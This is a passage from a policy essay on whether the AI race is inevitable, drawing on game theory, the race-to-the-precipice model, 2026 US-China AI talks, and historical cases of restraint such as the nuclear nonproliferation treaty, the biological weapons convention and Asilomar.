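Drago objects that the claim has narrowed from technology in general to technologies with a decisive advantage. He adds that the narrower claim is also unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive. This second objection succeeds only if the determinist judges the advantage after seeing whether people gave the technology up. The remark about cloning rests on how long cloned children take to grow up, which anyone could have estimated in advance. If the advantage is judged in advance, the premise is a testable and fairly plausible generalisation. But a few selected failures of restraint are not enough to establish it. Establishing it would require a list of technologies chosen for their expected advantage, including those that were successfully restrained.

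The more serious problem is that Barnett and colleagues concede that, for a technology with overwhelming advantages, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Yet they also say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. If governments can delay one technology and leave another alone, they can change which of the two comes first.

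### Changing the order

Differential technological development depends on being able to change the order in which technologies arrive. The tech tree fixes the order of two inventions only when one requires the other, and as Drago points out, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Suppose a method of attack, A2, requires an earlier invention, A1, and a defence, D2, requires D1. If there are no other dependencies, the four inventions can arrive in six different orders, and in three of them D2 arrives before A2.

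His main historical example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while coal was still cheaper, because they expected burning coal to do serious harm, and they supported the new industries until these could compete. No law of technology required them to invest when they did, and without their money fossil fuels would have kept their lead for longer. He also observes that Mechanize itself practises differential development, because it is trying to bring forward full automation before anyone has built competitive tools that keep people in work.

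The method fails if researchers can develop the defence D2 only by studying the attack A2, because D2 then comes last in every possible order and delaying A2 delays D2 as well. Some safeguards for AI may be like this, because a researcher cannot fully test a method of control on a system that doesn't exist yet. Even then, a laboratory could build A2 in a secure facility and not release it until D2 was ready, provided that its security held and no rival released its own version first.

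It can also be hard to tell which technologies to favour. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. Drago admits that differential development is difficult and takes a lot of money and a clear view of the problems to avoid.

The fourth premise concerns a choice of this kind, between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no people at all. They argue that robots will outcompete tools like the vacuum cleaner in the long run because human effort no longer limits the work.

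Drago answers that people who fear for their jobs will pay well for tools that keep them competitive, so there is a market for the alternative. Developers also depend on a small number of researchers, who can choose what to work on. He cites a report that one of them initially turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This argument covers the coming years, and does little to show that tools that assist workers will still compete once machines can do the whole job better. The scarcity of researchers would also matter less if AI systems took over the research. Drago himself thinks the opportunity may not last, because people who have already lost their wages cannot buy tools to protect them.

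### Determinism as a reason for politics

Someone who thinks technology strongly shapes society may have more reason to care about politics. States that live on oil revenue often treat their citizens worse than states that depend on taxing their citizens' work, because their rulers rely less on the people. By the same reasoning, a government that could run its economy on machines would need its people less. A determinist who expects full automation should therefore want strong legal and democratic protections in place before it arrives, while workers can still bargain for them.

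In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become vastly better off, partly because people also earn money from investments. But a person with no investments gains nothing from this, and the number of such people depends on taxes, pensions, inheritance and public ownership, which technology does not determine.

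*Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), a University of Sussex summary of work by two technology policy researchers, makes the related argument that the future depends on who has power over choices about technology. The researchers want wider public participation in those choices and support for a greater variety of technologies. These changes would do little to stop an invention that several rivals are determined to have, but they could affect who benefits from it.

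Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it happens can matter. Britain was probably going to lose most of its empire whatever anyone did, because it was too small to govern so much of the world indefinitely. The American colonies left after a war, while Canada and Australia became independent gradually and mostly in peace. When British India became independent in 1947, partition drove millions of people from their homes and killed hundreds of thousands. A politician in 1946 who believed Indian independence was inevitable would have been right, but how it would happen was still largely undecided.

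## Do rivals have to race even when racing endangers them all?

People who make the competitive claim assume that a country's rivals will race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that assumption is reasonable.

Suppose two countries, North and South, must each decide whether to race towards a powerful technology or hold back, without seeing what the other decides. The numbers show how good each result is for each country.

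| | South holds back | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 4 each | North 0, South 3 |
| North races | North 3, South 0 | 1 each |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If South holds back, North does better by holding back too (4 rather than 3). If South races, North does better by racing (1 rather than 0). Let p be the probability, in North's judgement, that South will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p to North on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when

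4p > 1 + 2p, that is, when p > 1/2.

Both countries like the same outcome best. But if each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will hold back, both will race, and each gets 1 instead of 4. Each can then point to the other's racing as proof that it was right to race. Expecting a race therefore helps to cause one, so an adviser who convinces North's government that South will never stop may make his own forecast come true.

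The confidence they need depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −4 rather than 0, because the loser expects to be conquered, North should hold back only if p is above 5/6. Two governments that would both prefer restraint may easily fail to trust each other that much.

### When trust is not enough

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, while holding back is still worth 4p. Racing is therefore better by one point whatever p is. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer solves the problem, because North gains by racing even if it knows South will hold back. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

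Whether a lone racer gets 3 or 5 depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose winning is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. A racer who puts the chance of disaster at one in six expects 5 on average and is in a prisoner's dilemma. One who puts it at one in two expects only 3 and is in an assurance game. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the racer puts the chance of disaster above one in three. Christiano estimates roughly even odds of disaster from a hasty build-up, so a government that believed him would be in the assurance game.

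Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute on similar grounds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) They agree that people who want their country to race are describing a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that these people overestimate the winner's gains and underestimate the risks of haste. They add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. They also warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers in such tables beyond their order, and the same caution applies to the numbers here.

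### What verification changes

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the countries need a way to make cheating unattractive. Suppose they agree to hold back, inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and a cheat who is caught pays a penalty F. A country that cheats while the other keeps its word can then expect 5 − dF, against 4 for keeping the agreement. Mutual restraint is stable when

5 − dF ≤ 4, that is, when dF ≥ 1.

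With a penalty of 4, d has to be at least 1/4, so inspectors who would miss three cheats out of four could be good enough. With a penalty of 2, they have to catch at least half. If the penalty is smaller than 1, no inspection is good enough, because a country would cheat even if it were sure to be caught.

"Stable" here means only that neither side gains by cheating a partner who is certain to comply. If a side that cheats is penalized only when the other complied, holding back is better when p is above 1/(dF). Better inspection therefore reduces how much the two countries need to trust each other.

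| Chance of catching a cheat, with a penalty of 4 | Confidence needed that the other side will comply |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 25% |

At 50%, a cheat can expect 5 − 2 = 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the assurance game we started with.

There is no world police force to punish a cheat, so the simplest penalty is for the other side to start racing again. Both countries then drop from 4 points to 1, and the cheat loses 3 points for each year of renewed racing. But this wouldn't deter a country that expected a few months' secret lead to be enough to win for good. Inspectors would have to catch it early, which is one reason people who design AI agreements concentrate on the large stocks of chips that training requires.

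### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the simple case of two countries choosing once between two options to any number of teams, each choosing how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a less able team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

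A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

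They solve the model for three states of knowledge. When µ is 2, meaning that capability can affect the score twice as much as recklessness, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
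| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. But more teams can mean less danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. A more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had a similar finding about who takes the risks, as its title indicates.

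Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everybody knows, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. If it is ahead by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that cannot see how close the race is do not cut safety because it is close. However, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

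This finding applies less directly to verification, which also depends on rivals knowing more about each other. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and the information that harms them is about who is ahead, while inspectors need to know whether each side is keeping to a limit. In practice, inspectors would probably learn something about who is ahead as well, so a treaty would have to restrict what they could report. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

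The model also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. A team that thinks its methods are safer than they are would take more risk than these figures imply. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. Competition would remain, but in their model less enmity between teams (a lower e) always makes the race less dangerous.

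### Pastures, fisheries and rival states

"The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is the most famous statement of the pessimistic view. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The households on the potholed lane reason the same way. Hardin thought the solution was either private ownership or rules enforced by an authority. Rival states can use neither, because the risk of a runaway AI can't be confined to one owner's property and no authority can enforce rules on both the United States and China.

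The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people actually managed shared pastures, fisheries and water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and could keep half the fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers who had fought violently over the best places listed the fishing places and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved to the next place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it was would be there to notice an intruder, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

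Ostrom also described commons that their users had failed to save, including other Turkish fisheries. The successful commons tended to have clear membership, rules the users had made themselves, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew for repeat offenders. Hardin later conceded he should have written about the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons.

Ostrom's evidence refutes the general claim that people with a shared problem and selfish motives need a ruler to solve it, but we can learn less from it about superpowers. Anyone in Törbel could count cows, but the operators of a data centre can hide what its chips are doing. The villagers met every year for centuries and could repair the damage done by one extra cow, so they could fine someone lightly and try again. In a race for superintelligence, a single successful cheat might leave no chance to try again.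 Ostrom's villages also had national governments behind them, which mostly tolerated their rules and could keep order if these broke down.

Cooperation is in some ways easier for states than for farmers who share a canal. Only a few countries are close to building the most capable AI, while a canal may have hundreds of users. Each government can also apply Hardin's remedy at home by imposing the same limit on all its laboratories at once. An agreement between the United States and China would depend on both governments doing so.

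### The missile gap

Rivals have raced because one overestimated the other. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence officials predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, American officials had used spy satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, and the United States was well ahead.

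The correction did not end the race. Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union also built rapidly and overtook the American total around the end of the decade. It might have done so anyway, so we cannot say how much of its buildup the original error caused. But satellites corrected the error only after it had shaped budgets and an election, and the two governments did not yet have an agreement that satellites could help enforce. Satellites later made it possible for them to agree limits on missiles in 1972. This history does not justify simply trusting a rival, since in the same period the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

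### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, held official talks about it in Geneva in May 2024 and set up a new dialogue in the autumn of 2026. Just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), the American side proposed that each country notify the other of certain problems, and Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats".

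Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the dialogue to systems beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the announcement, Aalok Mehta, an AI policy researcher in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

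The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described a somewhat larger plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said that nobody should have illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods would be useful even without limits, because an American laboratory gains little if a dangerous Chinese model escapes through a flaw that Americans already know how to find.

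Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said in the interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

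The main evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They have not said which operations count as major, or whether an officer's approval of a machine's recommendation counts as human involvement if the officer has only ten seconds to give it.

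Neither government has offered to slow down. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Two days later he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted in a post that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The evidence for China is less direct. Xi has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and told Trump that competition should stay within bounds. But he also described a healthy "race of catching up with one another", as the Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports, and did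 not propose that either country stop.

### Which game are they playing?

Xi's appeals for human control do not show that China is in an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, each side wants the other to hold back, so a government that intended to race would make the same appeals. If China is many years behind in making its own chips, as Bessent believes, it also has another reason to want a joint slowdown. An offer to accept limits and inspection at home if the other side did the same would be much better evidence, but neither government has made one.

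Trump's position may fit neither game. At Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, opposed anything to "control and stifle" it. Someone who holds that view would rather both countries race than both hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock. Verification cannot help in that case, because he would not want mutual restraint even if each side could be sure the other would comply. Evidence that racing is more dangerous than he thinks could change his position. He also said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, so his view may be less settled than his other remarks suggest.

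On narrower matters, the two governments look much more like players in an assurance game. Neither gains much if the other misreads an AI accident as an attack, and both would lose badly from a war that a machine started. They can cooperate on warnings without giving up any lead, which is probably why they began there. Keeping humans in charge of weapons is harder, since a commander may want to act faster than his opponent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions for this reason.

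For now, the evidence on the pace of AI development best fits a prisoner's dilemma, though Washington may be in what game theorists call deadlock, where it would rather race than have both sides stop. Each government sees a large prize in being ahead, and neither has a tested way to check whether the other has stopped. It is therefore fair to say that they are racing. The case that they have no alternative is much weaker, because the payoffs depend on how dangerous they think AI is, and the chance of catching a cheat depends on inspections they have not yet tried to negotiate.

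The American lead could also allow more caution, though Bessent treats it as a reason to press on. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the further ahead a team is, the more safety precautions it can take without losing the race. With a lead of 0.4, a team facing a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one facing a milder rival (e = 0.5) chooses 0.8. Chip restrictions may lengthen the lead, but they may also increase the enmity. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions in kind. If the United States never uses any of its lead to be more careful, the restrictions will have made the rivalry worse without making the technology safer.

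## Have societies ever held back a dangerous technology?

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people slow technologies down all the time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that many people who feared AI seemed to regard this as a radical step without precedent. Anyone who remembers only the failures, such as the censorship of printing or the American limits on encryption, will similarly conclude that nobody can hold back a useful technology.

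Grace begins with technologies that nobody wants. Engineers could build a machine that spreads caviar on roads, but they have no reason to. She argues that if a superintelligent system would probably destroy whoever switched it on, it is at least as useless as the caviar machine, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. She recognises that this argument works only if the builders understand the danger. A laboratory that wrongly expects its system to make a fortune still has a strong incentive to build it.

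Her list of valuable technologies is therefore more important. She guesses that people have drastically slowed the technologies on it out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The list also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban is evidence that a technology can be held back, but if one of those vaccines would have worked, the ban led to many deaths and is equally good evidence that restraint can be unwise.

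Grace also points out that useful inventions can wait for years when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. The delay to penicillin supports this, but it isn't evidence of political agency, because nobody chose it.

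### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected cases more systematically. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weapons that governments considered and gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material to be scattered over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The civilian cases include mechanised sawmills, which investors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

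Maas counts about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. Some look doubtful. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly. He lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians have since found that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops. The shoguns restricted guns more than they banned them, and they could do so partly because Japan had little contact with foreign rivals.

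Even so, Maas explains well why people underestimate restraint. People know about the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but few hear about the proposals that were cancelled. Those who do tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

Advocates of restraint can just as easily make the opposite mistake of crediting prudence for every abandoned design. The nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's cases, was dangerous, but it was also expensive, and long-range missiles could do its job. A case counts as restraint only if the technology was feasible and somebody wanted it, so historians have to find out what the people who gave it up believed at the time. Maas accepts that some of them thought the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that others lost a bureaucratic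 fight. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

A few good cases can refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but we can't infer from them how often it succeeds. It is more useful to look closely at a few cases in which the technology clearly worked or was clearly within reach.

### The nuclear powers that never appeared

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 countries had the bomb (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

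Seven states probably had nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

Kennedy said his forecast might come true "unless we are successful" in the test ban talks. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that still allowed underground tests. The gap between his figures and the real ones shows that the bomb was not bound to keep spreading at the speed he described, but because his forecast was conditional, the gap is not a simple measure of how wrong he was.

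The shortfall occurred even though many states were interested in the bomb. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), a paper from a German institute for international affairs, counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring the bomb since 1970. Of these, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have it now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

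Scholars disagree about why countries gave up the bomb. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* reviews research on a closely related question and sorts the explanations for joining such treaties into five categories: national security, international pressure, global norms, the benefits a treaty offers its members, and domestic politics. Most of these also appear in accounts of giving up the bomb.

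South Korea shows how security guarantees and pressure can work together. It began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States found out and warned that continuing would endanger the alliance, and South Korea backed down. It had less need for a bomb while the United States promised to protect it, and building one risked losing that protection.

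In Sweden, cost seems to have mattered more. Swedish scientists had made good progress towards a nuclear weapon by the 1960s, but military commanders realised that the money would come out of their budgets for aircraft and other conventional forces.

Military force has a mixed record of holding back dangerous technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

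Japan fits almost every explanation for why countries forgo nuclear weapons. It has long been able to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, so it could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. It also has American protection, a public that remembers Hiroshima, an anti-nuclear movement, and treaty obligations. Because all of these have been present together for decades, we can't determine from Japan's history which of them were necessary to keep it from building a bomb.

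### Measuring what the treaty did

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Its members, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. SWP describes the treaty's core as a bargain in which each state gives up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same. In game theory terms, this bargain is an assurance game, and the treaty helps states trust each other.

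Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Supporters of the treaty believe that inspections make cheating riskier by showing governments what their rivals are doing.

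But this record could look just as good if the treaty had done nothing, because countries choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in the bomb and 20 want it. All 80 join the treaty because they give up nothing by doing so, and 4 of the 20 join as well. Exactly half of the countries that want the bomb start a programme, among members and non-members alike.

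| | Countries | Start a programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 84 | 2 | 2% |
| Non-members | 16 | 8 | 50% |

In this example, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty appear to be about twenty times less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons, even though the treaty has no effect. This difference can arise because countries choose whether to join, whereas the people in the air raid drew lots for their shelter.

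CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why it is hard to tell whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reduced proliferation. Some countries joined because they did not want the bomb anyway. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In others, a government that wanted the bomb came to power after the country had joined. The treaty restrains only countries that would otherwise have tried to build the bomb, and these countries have good reason to pretend they never wanted it. Of 13 statistical studies, 6 found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, while 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

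In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around the problem by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired countries that were alike on this and other measures, except that one had joined and the other had not. A pair might be two industrial countries with similar rivalries. If the matching works, the countries outside the treaty indicate what the members would have done without it.

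Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% if it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% if it was a party to it, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government's secret wish for a bomb is hard to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this, tested their result, and found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse it. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical evidence so far but warns that the question may never have a definite answer.

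Comparing members with non-members may also understate the NPT's effect, because the treaty can restrain both. If Egypt's restraint makes its neighbours feel safer, they have less reason to want the bomb, even if they never sign the treaty. The NPT probably prevented some countries from seeking the bomb, although it depended on alliances and inspections to do so, and nobody knows how many countries it stopped.

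### Arms control since New START

Limits on the number of nuclear-armed countries have lasted better than limits on the size of their arsenals. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year of the other's sites. The inspections had stopped well before then, first because of the pandemic and then because of the war in Ukraine.

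Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to respect New START's central limits for one more year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he would seek a wider arrangement that included China. China has resisted, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 of the world's 12,187 warheads, but finds that it is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

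The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Even if this account is accurate, such a statement does not limit any weapons.

The NPT is under strain as well. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row. SIPRI's director called this another blow to the bargain in which other states go without the bomb while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. SWP is less worried, because the conference broke down over how to describe Iran's nuclear programme, and delegations used their closing speeches to defend the treaty. SWP argues that states keep to the treaty because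 they do not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and that a failed conference does not change that.

SWP expects more serious trouble if Russia and China keep using their nuclear arsenals to shield attempts to seize territory while American protection becomes less reliable. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for promises that Russia later broke. Politicians in Poland, Germany, Sweden and Finland now discuss whether their countries will need their own nuclear options. No American ally is known to have decided to build a bomb. But if American protection was a large part of why they held back, more than fifty years of restraint does not guarantee that they will hold back for another ten.

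### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Germs spread unpredictably, take days to work and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. His advisers also saw that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale, so the United States had more to gain from a world without them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

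The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together became the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of people working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox, but its weapons scientists kept working with the virus afterwards.

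In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the real size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Later that year a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

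The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A country that cheated therefore had little chance of being caught or punished. Negotiators spent years in the 1990s drafting rules for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of honest drug companies.

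Distrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped, but it had no convincing way to show it.

The United States destroyed its stocks, and most members of the convention appear to have complied. Grace, who includes biological weapons on her list, wonders whether they "just aren't useful", which would make restraint easy. They may not be useful to most armies, but the Soviet government evidently thought they were, and its program alone produced tons of anthrax.

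### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

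In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind. One group of experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Another would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed a sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into conditions for its grants, which it relaxed over the following years as the feared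 accidents did not happen.

The full moratorium lasted about seven months. Because of it, the rules came before most of the experiments, though it did not stop genetic engineering and nobody intended it to. It succeeded partly because the field was small, most of the scientists depended on public grants, and Genentech, the first company founded to sell the new techniques, did not exist until 1976.

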